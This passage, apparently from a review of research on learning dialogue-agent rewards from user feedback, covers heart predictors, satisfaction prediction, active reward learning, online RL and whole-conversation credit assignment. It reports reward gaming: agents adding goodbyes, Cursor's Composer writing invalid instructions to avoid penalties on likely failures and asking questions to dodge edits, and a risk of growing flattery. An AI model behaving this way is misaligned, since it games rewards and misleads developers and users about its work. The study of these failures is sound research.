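| Change in users' hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts (%) | 11.4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Replies containing "bye" (%) | 0.72 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The predictor put the three versions in the right order but overestimated both gains. The overestimates are within the live test's margin of error.

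The smaller gain is less certain than it looks. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce 1,000 hearts, and a 9.7% gain raises that to 1,097. If hearts are independent of each other, the standard error of the difference is about √(1,000 + 1,097) = 46, so the gap of 97 is 2.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3.4% of the time, which matches the p-value Han and colleagues report.

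But hearts are probably not independent, because Meta randomised users and one user can give several hearts. If everyone who gave hearts gave exactly two, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The larger gain would still be clear, at 4.1 standard errors. Even so, a 28% increase on a rate of 0.1% is only 0.028 percentage points. The link with retention was based on differences of 10 points, so it gives little reason to expect that the extra hearts would bring people back.

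Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores learned from preference pairs have no fixed zero. Adding 1 to every score would turn the 16% loss into 10%. The drop of 0.25 points is easier to interpret. If it were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time.

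The agent also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people often add one as they leave. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. One high-scoring response to a user's hello was that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The heart predictor gave higher scores to replies that sounded like the end of a conversation, while Chai's predictor, which counted later messages, gave lower scores to the last reply. If the lonely man said his day was going badly, the heart predictor would tend to score encouragement and a list of resources higher than a question about what was wrong.

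The length test could not have detected this, and average length hardly changed. The goodbyes were not the main source of the extra hearts. If replies with "bye" still earned hearts at twice the average rate, the additional goodbyes would account for only about 2 points of the 28% gain. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

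### Forecasting hearts without checking facts

Han and colleagues found that their predictor was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and judged it useful only for improving tone. This finding is compatible with the correlation of 0.95. Suppose users give hearts to 0.2% of warm replies and 0.1% of plain ones, whether or not the facts are right. Model A is warm in 20% of its replies and wrong in 5%. Model B is warm in 80% and wrong in 20%. A predictor that detects only warmth will forecast heart rates of 0.12% for A and 0.18% for B. Both forecasts will be correct, but a developer who picks the model with the higher forecast will pick B, which is wrong four times as often.

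*GAUGE* (2026) provides evidence that approval can be nearly unrelated to correctness. Three people rated 150 conversations between task-oriented agents and simulated users, without knowing which agent they were reading. Two language models predicted the human satisfaction ratings with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, about as well as people predicted each other's. Yet satisfaction had almost no relation to whether the agent had completed the task. Ratings for respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return were also nearly unrelated to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.17 in either direction. The raters only read the conversations, whereas a real customer would eventually notice that a refund never arrived. In open-ended chat, though, a user may never find out that an answer was wrong.

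### When a good record stops predicting

Ten past models are a small sample, and a later study at Meta shows that a forecast can be accurate at first and then fail. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to estimate whether a user would start another session within six hours. The predictor scored each new version of an assistant on its replies to the same 4,832 conversations, and the researchers compared its average score with the current version's. They then ran live tests to measure the change in engagement over seven days.

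The predictor got the direction wrong in only eight of 286 early comparisons. The researchers also built a composite forecast, a weighted sum of four quantities that included the predictor's score and whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the current one. They then fixed the weights and applied both forecasts to later experiments. In the first new batch, the predictor got the direction wrong in all 22 comparisons between models from different tiers. The table shows the results for the second batch, which had 113 comparisons. Each method made a forecast only when its uncertainty range excluded zero.

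| Forecast | Forecasts made | Right direction | Wrong direction | No clear change in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone, same tier | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 |
| Composite, same tier | 42 | 25 | 0 | 17 |
| Predictor alone, different tiers | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| Composite, different tiers | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The composite did much better than the predictor alone because it used the tiers, not because it scored the replies more accurately. Within a tier, it was hardly better, and most of the choices Meta's developers use it for are within a tier. The researchers made every forecast before seeing the results, but decided to split the results by tier afterward. They also caution that engagement doesn't measure users' welfare.

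The relationship between benchmark scores and live results can also be unstable for code assistants. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared the two for 20 candidate models, tested in two phases, and found that one relationship between them changed sign from the first phase to the second. A developer who used the first-phase relationship to choose models in the second phase would have chosen the wrong ones.

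Forecasts from fixed prompts can fail because a new model changes what people ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two invented models that write emails. Success means a usable reply.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Routine requests in round two | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests in round two | 10 | 80 |
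| Success in round two | 83% | 72% |

Each model starts with 100 users who want a routine email and loses ten of them after an unusable reply. The new model writes excellent emails more often, so more of its users come back with a difficult request. It is at least as good as the old model on both routine and difficult requests, but its success rate in a live test is lower because more of its requests are difficult.

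In round two, the new model would have been 4.4 percentage points ahead if both models had received the old model's mix of requests, because one ninth of those requests are difficult and it does 40 points better on them. The harder mix it actually received lowers its success rate by 15.6 points, leaving it 11.1 points behind after rounding. Li proves that the two methods must agree on the winner when the lead on identical requests is large enough compared with the change in the mix and with how much the new model's success varies between requests. A live test isn't automatically the better guide, since in this example the fixed prompts identify the model that users would be better off with.

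### Predicting one user's satisfaction

Heart rates and engagement are averages over many people, but a reward applies to a particular reply to a particular user. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can predict that user's rating. In the study, 115 Chinese speakers, many of them students, planned meals, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill with an AI assistant. After each conversation, they rated every reply from 1 to 5. The 8,060 ratings averaged 4.23, and 16% were 3 or less, which the researchers counted as unsatisfactory.

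The main test used 6,474 of these replies from 90 users. The best method predicted a user's rating in one kind of task by first summarising that user's conversations and ratings from the other kinds of task. The summary described what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5 for that user, and any special requirements and preferred format. A small language model then rated the new reply, and a final step adjusted its ratings to match how generously the user had scored in the past.

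F1 in the table combines the share of flagged replies that really were unsatisfactory with the share of unsatisfactory replies that the method flagged.

| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|
| Five judges with no information about the user | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Copying the user's rating of a similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with a summary of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

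Knowing the user clearly helped, but the results were still weak. A correlation of 0.36 explains 13% of the variance in the ratings. Calling every reply unsatisfactory would give an F1 of about 0.27, which most of the uninformed judges did not beat. A stronger language model, GPT-5.4 mini, raised the correlation to 0.42 on a subset of 20 users.

Copying a user's old rating achieved most of the gain in correlation without judging the new reply. This suggests that much of the gain comes from knowing which users give high scores. That knowledge is useless as a reward, because it adds the same amount to the score of every reply the agent might send to a given user. The summary's larger advantage in finding unsatisfactory replies is better evidence that it helps a judge assess the reply itself.

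Information about the user does not always help a model predict their judgements. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users assessed personalised research reports, and four language models tried to predict what the users had disliked. The models were given the users' papers and six worked examples. Each disliked item came with two liked ones, so always answering "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the models did better than this baseline.

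Wang and colleagues also used their judge to compare current assistants at 300 points in the recorded conversations. Kimi K2.6 came first with an average predicted rating of 4.81, and MiniMax M2.7 came last with 4.43. The original users never saw these new replies, so the ranking depends on a judge that agreed only modestly with those users. The researchers recommend using the judge to screen models before a study with real users.

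In a separate test, three smaller models that were not in that ranking received excerpts from the same user's earlier conversations. Predicted satisfaction fell slightly for all three. The excerpts showed what the user had asked for but not which answers the user had liked, because they did not include the user's ratings.

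## Estimating the reward while the agent is learning

Most of the predictors described so far learned from old conversations and then stayed fixed. But reinforcement learning changes the agent, so a fixed predictor soon has to score replies unlike the ones it learned from. Developers can keep updating the predictor while the agent learns, using reactions from the people talking to the agent.

### How a fixed predictor goes out of date

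Suppose people like replies more as they get longer, up to about 150 words, and less after that. A developer collects judgements on replies of 50 to 100 words and fits a linear predictor to them. The predictor gives longer replies higher scores, which is correct in that range. Training then pushes the agent towards 300 words, and the predicted score keeps rising even after people start to like the replies less.

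More judgements of short replies would not help, because the line already fits them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general problem. When a reward model can't match people's preferences exactly, training finds the best fit to the replies in the training data, and the best fit changes when the agent's replies change. Even with unlimited judgements of the original replies, the agent may never reach the policy that people would like best. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen language models, uses work on coding agents to argue more broadly that no fixed reward function stays effective as an agent improves.

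Users change too, as Serban and colleagues suspected when MILABOT's lead disappeared within weeks. *What you reward is what you learn* tested a talking robot for 12 days in a Japanese shopping mall, but could not fairly compare the robot's learned speaking styles with random ones. It had tested the learned styles mostly on weekdays and the random ones mainly on holidays, when visitors behaved differently.

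The robot kept a running count of successes (α) and failures (β) for each speaking style. A forgetting factor λ can make old evidence count for less:

α ← λα + r and β ← λβ + (1 − r)

Here r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With λ = 0.99, a success from 100 encounters ago counts 0.37 times as much as a new one. The robot then adapts faster when its users change, but it never has more than about 100 encounters' worth of evidence. The published results used λ = 1, which weights all encounters equally.

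### Why not ask every user?

Having users rate every conversation would keep the labels up to date. *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) describes a telephone system for finding restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge that learned from such ratings alone. The system began by choosing its actions at random. Over 24 days, 252 paid callers made 2,960 calls, and after each call they pressed 1 if they believed they had completed their assigned task and 0 if not. After 680 calls, callers rated the system about as highly as one trained on a user simulator.

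The caller's answer measures subjective success. Objective success means the system supplied everything the assigned task required. The two measures moved together at first but diverged after about 1,500 calls. The table shows the percentage of calls that callers reported as successful.

| System | Tasks fully completed | Callers who reported success after a completed task | Callers who reported success after an incomplete task |
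|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 17.7 | 80 | 26 |
| While learning from callers | 53.8 | 94 | 57 |
| Trained on a simulator | 63.7 | 94 | 68 |

A reported success earned the system 20 points. For the random system, completing the task was therefore worth an average of 20 × (0.80 − 0.26) = 10.8 points more than not completing it. For the simulator-trained system, the difference was only 20 × (0.94 − 0.68) = 5.2 points. The better system thus gained less reward from completing the task, and a predictor fitted to the early ratings would also be wrong about the later ones.

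Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily notice a failure when a system behaves oddly, but tend to report success when it behaves sensibly. Callers' forgetfulness may also explain part of this pattern. If a caller forgets to ask for the postcode, the task counts as incomplete even though the system answered every question. Such cases probably make up a larger share of failures once a system works well, so callers may be right to rate some of these failed calls as successes.

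There are other reasons to distrust ratings. Su and colleagues report that paid callers worry that their answers will affect their pay. Real customers may be too polite to complain, or may hang up as soon as they have the information. Visitors to the shopping mall rated so generously that the researchers counted a 5 out of 7 as a failure.

Wrong ratings greatly harm learning. When Gašić and colleagues gave a simulated system the wrong reward 30% of the time, its success rate fell much further than when they added errors to the user input it received. They also trained one policy on 1,952 recorded calls and another on only the 1,362 in which the caller's rating agreed with the objective result. The second policy, which had less data but more accurate ratings, did better with simulated callers.

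Discarding the calls where the two measures disagree is a reasonable precaution in a laboratory, but it is wasteful. Su and colleagues needed 700 to 850 calls to collect 500 usable ones. It also requires knowing what the caller wanted, which a developer with real customers does not know.

### A predictor trained on simulated callers

Su and colleagues first tried to predict success without asking anyone whether a dialogue had succeeded. A user simulator generates a goal for each dialogue, so a program can check whether the system met it and label the dialogue automatically. They trained a recurrent neural network on these labels. For each turn, the network received 74 numbers describing what the caller seemed to want, the system's belief state, the system's action and how many turns had passed. At the end of the dialogue, it predicted success or failure. When trained on 18,000 dialogues,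 it had an F1 score above 0.93 on new simulated dialogues, and it still worked fairly well when trained on 1,000.

The researchers then kept the predictor unchanged and used it to reward a new system during calls with paid callers. After 500 calls, this system did about as well as one trained only on calls where the subjective and objective results agreed, and it didn't need to discard any calls.

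But most failed simulated dialogues ran to the 30-turn limit, whereas real callers hung up when they lost patience. A predictor trained on simulations could learn to recognise failure by length and then miss the failure when a real caller gives up after four turns. A good simulator also takes a lot of work to build.

### Asking only when unsure

*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) trained the predictor on real callers while the system was learning. To limit the number of questions callers were asked, it used active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label. The paper's restaurant system follows these steps after each call.

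#### Summarising the call

Calls differ in length, but the predictor takes an input of fixed size. A network called an encoder reads the turns forwards and backwards and produces 64 numbers for each turn. Averaging these numbers over all the turns gives a vector d that represents the whole call. During training, a second network tries to reconstruct every turn from d alone, so the encoder learns to keep the information needed to do this.

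This training needs no ratings, but Su and colleagues used 8,565 recorded calls for it, so their method reduces the need for ratings more than the need for conversations.

#### Predicting success

The predictor is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown quantity from similar past cases and also gives the uncertainty of the estimate. A formula called the kernel defines how similar two calls are:

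k(d, d′) = p² × exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

Here ‖d − d′‖ is the distance between the two vectors, p² sets how much the estimates can vary, and l sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. At a distance of l the exponential is 0.61, and at 3l it is 0.01, so a rating mainly affects the estimates for similar calls.

The formula includes the noise term σₙ² only when it compares a call with itself, to allow for wrong ratings. If nine callers report success after nearly identical calls and a tenth reports failure, the predictor can treat the tenth rating as a mistake instead of sharply changing its estimate. Su and colleagues chose the values of p, l and σₙ that best explained the ratings, and updated them as more ratings arrived.

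For a new call, the Gaussian process estimates a hidden score with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of success is

P = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A larger variance moves P towards 0.5.

#### Deciding whether to ask

The system asks the caller for a rating if P lies between 0.15 and 0.85. The first two calls in the table have the same mean but different variances.

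| Past ratings of similar calls | μ | σ² | μ / √(1 + σ²) | P | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Many | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.87 | No |
| None | 0 | Any | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

When a call resembles none of the rated ones, as in the last row, the mean returns to its starting value of 0, so the system always asks for a rating. Su and colleagues also made the system ask more often at the start by widening the range to cover every probability, then narrowing it over the first 50 calls.

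#### Updating the predictor and the policy

If the system asks, it uses the caller's answer to decide whether the call earns the 20 points for success, and adds the answer to the predictor's training data. If it doesn't ask, it uses the prediction instead. Either way, it updates its policy before the next call.

### What the questions achieved

Su and colleagues trained three copies of the system on 850 calls each. The system asked for a rating in 454 of these 2,550 calls (18%). For comparison, they trained another system that asked every caller for a rating and treated every answer as correct. The table shows the percentage of callers who reported success, with standard errors.

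| Stage of training | Asked every caller | Asked only when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Calls 400 to 500 | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 91.7 ± 1.6 |
| Calls 500 to 850 | 87.1 ± 1.0 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

The method eventually got better ratings than a system trained directly on ratings, while asking for less than a fifth as many. Su and colleagues think the noise term protected it from inconsistent answers. The later difference is statistically significant, but its standard errors match those calculated by treating all 1,050 calls as independent, so they don't account for chance differences in how each of the three copies developed. The table also counts only what callers reported, so a system that encouraged polite answers would look good too.

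The predictor was much worse at recognising failures. Callers also rated the 2,096 calls where the system didn't use their answer, and reported 204 failures. The predictor identified 52% of these failures, about 106, and labelled the rest successes. Its accuracy across all 2,096 calls was 95%, but labelling every call a success would have given 90%.

A missed failure rewards the system for the wrong behaviour. A failed call of eight turns should earn −8, but if the predictor misses the failure, the call earns 12, which is more than a successful call of ten turns. Among the calls where the system didn't ask, failures earned an average of 0.48 × 20 = 9.6 points too many, so the gap between success and failure shrank from 20 points to about 10. The system could still learn, because the predictor almost never mistook a success for a failure, but it learned less from each call.

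The damage would be worse if the missed failures were similar to one another. Suppose the system often gives callers the right restaurant but an old phone number, and the predictor gives such calls a 90% chance of success. The system then gets the full reward for this mistake and never asks the callers who could report it. Also asking a small random sample of callers would reveal such errors, though some of the questions would be unnecessary.

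### From restaurant calls to chat

Su and colleagues asked callers, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" That question wouldn't suit the lonely man, who wasn't looking for information. He could be asked whether he enjoyed the conversation, but he might say yes just to be polite, and he may not know until the next day whether it did him any good.

The rule for when to ask also works badly when users disagree. If 60% of users like a certain kind of reply and 40% dislike it, then after thousands of ratings the predictor will give a probability very close to 0.6. Since 0.6 lies between 0.15 and 0.85, the system keeps asking for ratings, even though more of them would barely improve the estimate. This mattered less for restaurant calls, because about nine in ten succeeded. A chat agent needs to separate uncertainty that more ratings can reduce from uncertainty that remains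 because users disagree.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system whose reward model estimates its own uncertainty. The system collects choices between two replies rather than judgments of whether a conversation succeeded. The reward model has several output layers, each of which scores the replies separately. Large differences between their scores indicate uncertainty, which the system uses to decide which replies to compare. It updates the reward model and the agent after every 64 requests.

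An agent trained with this method on fewer than 20,000 choices matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. The usual way is to collect all the choices from the original agent, fit a reward model once and then train the agent with it. Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage would grow to a thousandfold with a million choices, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

The experiment used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of people. The model made the choices, following the Bradley–Terry formula, and also judged the results. Real users may forget what they wanted, answer out of politeness or leave without choosing, and the experiment included none of these behaviours. It is good evidence that frequent updates make better use of each judgement, but it doesn't show how to get honest judgements from users.

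Frequent updates can also harm training. Asghari and colleagues found that performance under earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics. When the researchers updated a reward model during training without precautions, its accuracy soon fell almost to chance, and the agent did worse than one trained with a fixed reward model. Balancing the updates prevented this. In a separate comparison on five mathematics tests, balancing raised a small model's average score from 15.4% to 16.7%.

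### Learning from the next message

Developers can estimate the reward from a user's next message instead of asking the user questions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classified the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% repeated an earlier request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. Many longer conversations therefore consist largely of people trying to get a better answer.

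The researchers used these conversations to train a small Llama model in two ways. When a user gave feedback, the model revised its reply accordingly, and the new and old replies formed a preference pair. When there was no feedback, a language model summarised the user's preferences from past conversations. The agent then wrote 64 replies, and a reward model given the summary picked the best and worst to form a pair.

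For each method, the researchers also trained a version that ignored the user. The table shows each model's score on Arena-Hard and how often OpenAI's o3, acting as the user, preferred the model's reply over ChatGPT's original.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0 | 51.2 |
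| Reward model without a summary of the user | 47.9 | **64.4** |
| Reward model with a summary of the user | 51.3 | 64.3 |

Information about the user helped in that user's own conversations but made almost no difference on the general requests in Arena-Hard. This fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that many corrections express personal taste. In a blind comparison, ten people preferred replies from each of the two user-informed models to those from the untrained one nearly three quarters of the time.

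The feedback was of little use until the researchers filtered it. Rewrites raised the score on users' own conversations by 23.4 points with filtering but by only 2.5 without. The filter used a fixed reward model to discard any rewrite that scored lower than the original reply. Because this model determined which user feedback was kept, any blind spots it had would remain.

The experiment also used old conversations from WildChat, whose users had been responding to ChatGPT. The researchers corrected replies from Llama, so some of the users' complaints may have described faults that Llama's replies didn't have. The researchers expect much larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but they didn't test this.

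Feedback on bad replies can be useful even without a rewrite. In *The Verification Horizon*, annotators marked each part of a coding session as positive, neutral or negative. A model trained without the negative parts scored 37.2% on average across three programming tests, compared with 41.8% for a model trained on everything. Training the model to make the negative parts less likely raised the score on one of these tests from 54.2% with ordinary training to 59.8%.

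A live user normally sees only one reply, so they can't say whether another would have been better. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) studies agents that get one attempt at each task and one piece of feedback. The agent then makes further attempts in private and uses that feedback to score them itself. This lets it explore more without asking for more ratings, but it may learn from the wrong attempt if its scores are inaccurate.

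#### Updates for one user

An agent can also adapt to each user without retraining the language model. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, March 2026) describes one such method, VARS. It stores a user's preferences as short notes, such as to use Python when writing code. For each user it also keeps two lists of numbers that influence which notes the agent sees before it replies. One list carries over between sessions, and the other resets each session.

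The user's next message provides a reward r between −1 and 1. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" lower it, while words such as "thanks" and "continue" raise it. The size of the update is proportional to

A = g × (r − b)

where b is a running average of the user's past rewards and g is an estimate of how far the choice of notes was responsible. If A is positive, the user's numbers move towards the notes that the agent has just used, and if A is negative, they move away.

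Suppose b is 0.2 and the user writes "incorrect", so r is −1. If none of the notes was similar to the request, the method attributes the failure to the choice of notes and sets g to 0.9, which gives A = −1.08. If at least one note was clearly relevant, the reply is probably at fault, so the method sets g to 0.2 and A is only −0.24. Without this distinction, the numbers grew far too large and drifted in the wrong direction.

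Hao and colleagues compared VARS with an agent that wrote itself a summary after each session. A language model simulated 60 users with mathematics and programming tasks, each for 60 sessions. With VARS, 26.4% of sessions ran out of turns, compared with 28.8% for the other agent, and users wrote about 7% less. Both differences were significant in a one-sided test, the first only narrowly. The two agents completed about the same share of tasks.

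Keywords work better for a user who is correcting code than for the lonely man. If he writes "I can't continue like this", simple word matching could count "continue" as approval. But the error would affect only him, because VARS leaves the language model unchanged.

### Retraining on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its models on its users' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and almost every suggestion gets a reaction, so Cursor can use the reactions as the reward and doesn't need a predictor.

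In a simplified version of this reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance earns -0.15. The model therefore learns to suggest nothing when the chance is below 25%.

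The training method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, because reactions to an older model's suggestions no longer show how the current one should change. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost the whole reduction came from suggestions that users would have rejected.

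Cursor has also applied this approach to Composer, an agent that edits code according to written instructions, in work that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In live comparisons, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable these small improvements are.

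Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. It reads files and runs commands by writing instructions in a fixed format, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid instruction. Suppose Composer has a 30% chance of completing a hard task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Attempting the task gives an average reward of −0.4, but writing an invalid instruction avoids any penalty because the example is discarded. Composer learned to write invalid instructions on tasks it was likely to fail, and did so until Cursor began counting those instructions as failures.

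Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users are trying to get work done and will complain. But users only complain about faults they notice. People who enjoy flattery rarely complain about it, so a chat agent retrained every five hours could become more flattering with each version.

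Programmers usually respond to Composer's edits within an hour. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. Waiting would help a chat developer less, because if the man phones his former colleague, the call leaves no record in the chat.

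## Rewarding the whole conversation instead of the next reply

Suppose the lonely man types, "Help me write to my daughter." The agent can write a full letter right away, or it can first ask what he wants her to know. The table shows three turns of conversation after each choice, with invented scores for each reply.

| Turn | If the agent writes at once | Score | If the agent asks first | Score |
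|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A long letter about how much he misses her | 0.9 | "What would you most like her to know?" | 0.5 |
| 2 | A new version without the plea to visit | 0.6 | A letter saying he is well and proud of her | 0.9 |
| 3 | Another version, still too sad | 0.5 | The same letter with one line changed | 0.9 |
| Total | | 2.0 | | 2.3 |

After one turn, writing the letter scores higher than asking the question, but after three turns it scores lower. An agent trained only to raise the score of its next reply will write the letter, because a judge who sees only that reply has no reason to prefer the question.

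*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies a complete function, which also removes common words, though the user didn't ask for that. Another reply asks how the function should work. A language model that rates helpfulness scores the first reply higher. Both replies score zero on tests, because the first contains faulty code and the second contains none. But the conversation that began with questions ended in code that passed every test, while the other never produced a correct program.

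Training on checkable answers can make agents even quicker to answer. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *ICPO* that a model rewarded only for correct solutions to mathematics problems became more likely to attempt an answer when a problem was incomplete. They then removed one or two conditions from some training problems and gave a reward of 1 for any response to these that did not attempt a solution. In the test, a simulated user revealed each problem bit by bit. The larger of two models solved 35.4% of the problems before training, 47.2% after ordinary training and 55.4% with the new reward. The reported 75% improvement seems to compare gains over the untrained model, because accuracy was only 17% higher than with ordinary training for the larger model and 26% higher for the smaller one. The test also favours waiting by design, because the user keeps adding information. A refusal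 earned the same reward as a good question, so this method teaches a model when to hold off answering but not what to ask.

### Dividing one score among many turns

A developer could instead score only the finished conversation, but a single score doesn't show how much each reply contributed to it. Working that out is called credit assignment. Simple training methods skip this step and make every reply in a well-rated conversation more likely, even a clumsy one. The resulting errors average out only over many rated conversations.

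*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) describes a predictor that learns a score for each reply, such that the scores add up to the person's rating of the whole conversation. A single conversation can't determine the split, because any set of scores with the right total fits. Several conversations together can. Suppose three short chats contain these replies:

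- a question and a suggestion, rated 5
- a question and a lecture, rated 2
- a suggestion and a lecture, rated 3

The only scores that fit all three are 2 for the question, 3 for the suggestion and 0 for the lecture.

Adding up scores treats each reply as having its own value, but a question may be worth something only if a later reply uses the answer. The predictor's input ends with the reply it is scoring, so a question gets credit for what usually follows. In the second chat, the question earns 2 even if the lecture ignored the answer.

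Having people judge every turn would not solve this. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a rater can't tell whether the agent should answer or ask a question without seeing the user's response and what the agent does with it.

### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues therefore based their reward on comparing two complete conversations with the same opening. A preference model estimates the probability that one is better than the other. During training, the agent also learns to estimate, at each point, its chance of producing the preferred conversation. A reply's credit depends on how much it changes that chance. A question that raises it from 0.50 to 0.60 gets a credit of roughly 0.10, even though the conversations are compared only at the end.

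They tested this with a small language model playing a teacher and another model playing a student with a private preference, such as for discussion over lectures. For comparison, they trained a teacher on judgements of single replies, with the judge considering each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Google's Gemini Ultra then compared the resulting lessons. With the larger of two model sizes, it preferred a teacher trained on whole conversations 82% of the time when a conventional reward model supplied the reward, and more than 90% of the time when training used comparisons of conversations directly. With the smaller size, the figures were 55% and 72%.

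Shani and colleagues trained another teacher by continuing the conversation after each of two candidate replies and comparing the endings. They made these comparisons only before training, and looking ahead this way did not help. A smaller judge preferred this teacher to the one trained on single replies only 48.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that the comparisons become inaccurate as training changes the agent, because they reflect how the old agent would have continued.

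Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences for training, and no real students took part, so the experiment shows that the teachers learned to hold conversations that Gemini prefers. A reward for the whole conversation also doesn't have to serve the user. In the researchers' other test, for example, the agent sold cars, and its reward was the sale price.

Comparing complete conversations takes people a lot of work, and most existing preference pairs differ only in the last reply. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated pairs that differ over several turns. They took the opening of an existing conversation and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both user and assistant for up to five turns. In the good version, the assistant answered normally. In the bad version, it first changed the user's request into a similar but different one and then answered that. Someone who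 asked for a vegetarian dinner might get an excellent recipe for a vegetarian lunch, and the next reply would also answer a slightly different request. This is a subtler form of the method of Cuayáhuitl and colleagues, who replaced human replies with random sentences.

The researchers added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward predictor on both sets. They used it to choose the best of two, four or eight replies on each of three turns. Gemini preferred the resulting conversations to those produced using a predictor trained on the ordinary pairs alone, and this preference generally grew with the number of replies to choose from. On RewardBench, which mainly tests single replies, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, mostly because of better results on reasoning.

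Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote the extra pairs and judged the conversations, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. Unlike the letter example, none of the pairs is built to contain a reply that looks good at first and causes trouble later. Every reply in each bad conversation misses the request, so a predictor could detect the fault from any single turn.

### Simulating what comes next

Wu and colleagues estimate a reply's later effect directly. After each candidate reply, a user simulator continues the conversation with the agent for a few turns, and a formula scores the result:

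score = task result − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

Length is the amount of text the user reads and writes, λ sets the penalty for it, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The reply's reward is the average score over the simulated continuations. If a reply asks a question and its three continuations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, its reward is 0.8, even though it contains no answer. In tests with article writing, looking ahead worked better than scoring the reply alone, and looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

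The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and tested it with simulated users. They gave the simulator the user's goal, such as recreating an existing article with the agent's help.

| Model | Similarity to target article | Programs passing tests (%) | Maths answers correct (%) | Interactivity when writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Instructed to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
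| Trained with simulated continuations | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

Interactivity improved the most, but a language model scored it in the test, and training had rewarded something very similar. The articles improved much less.

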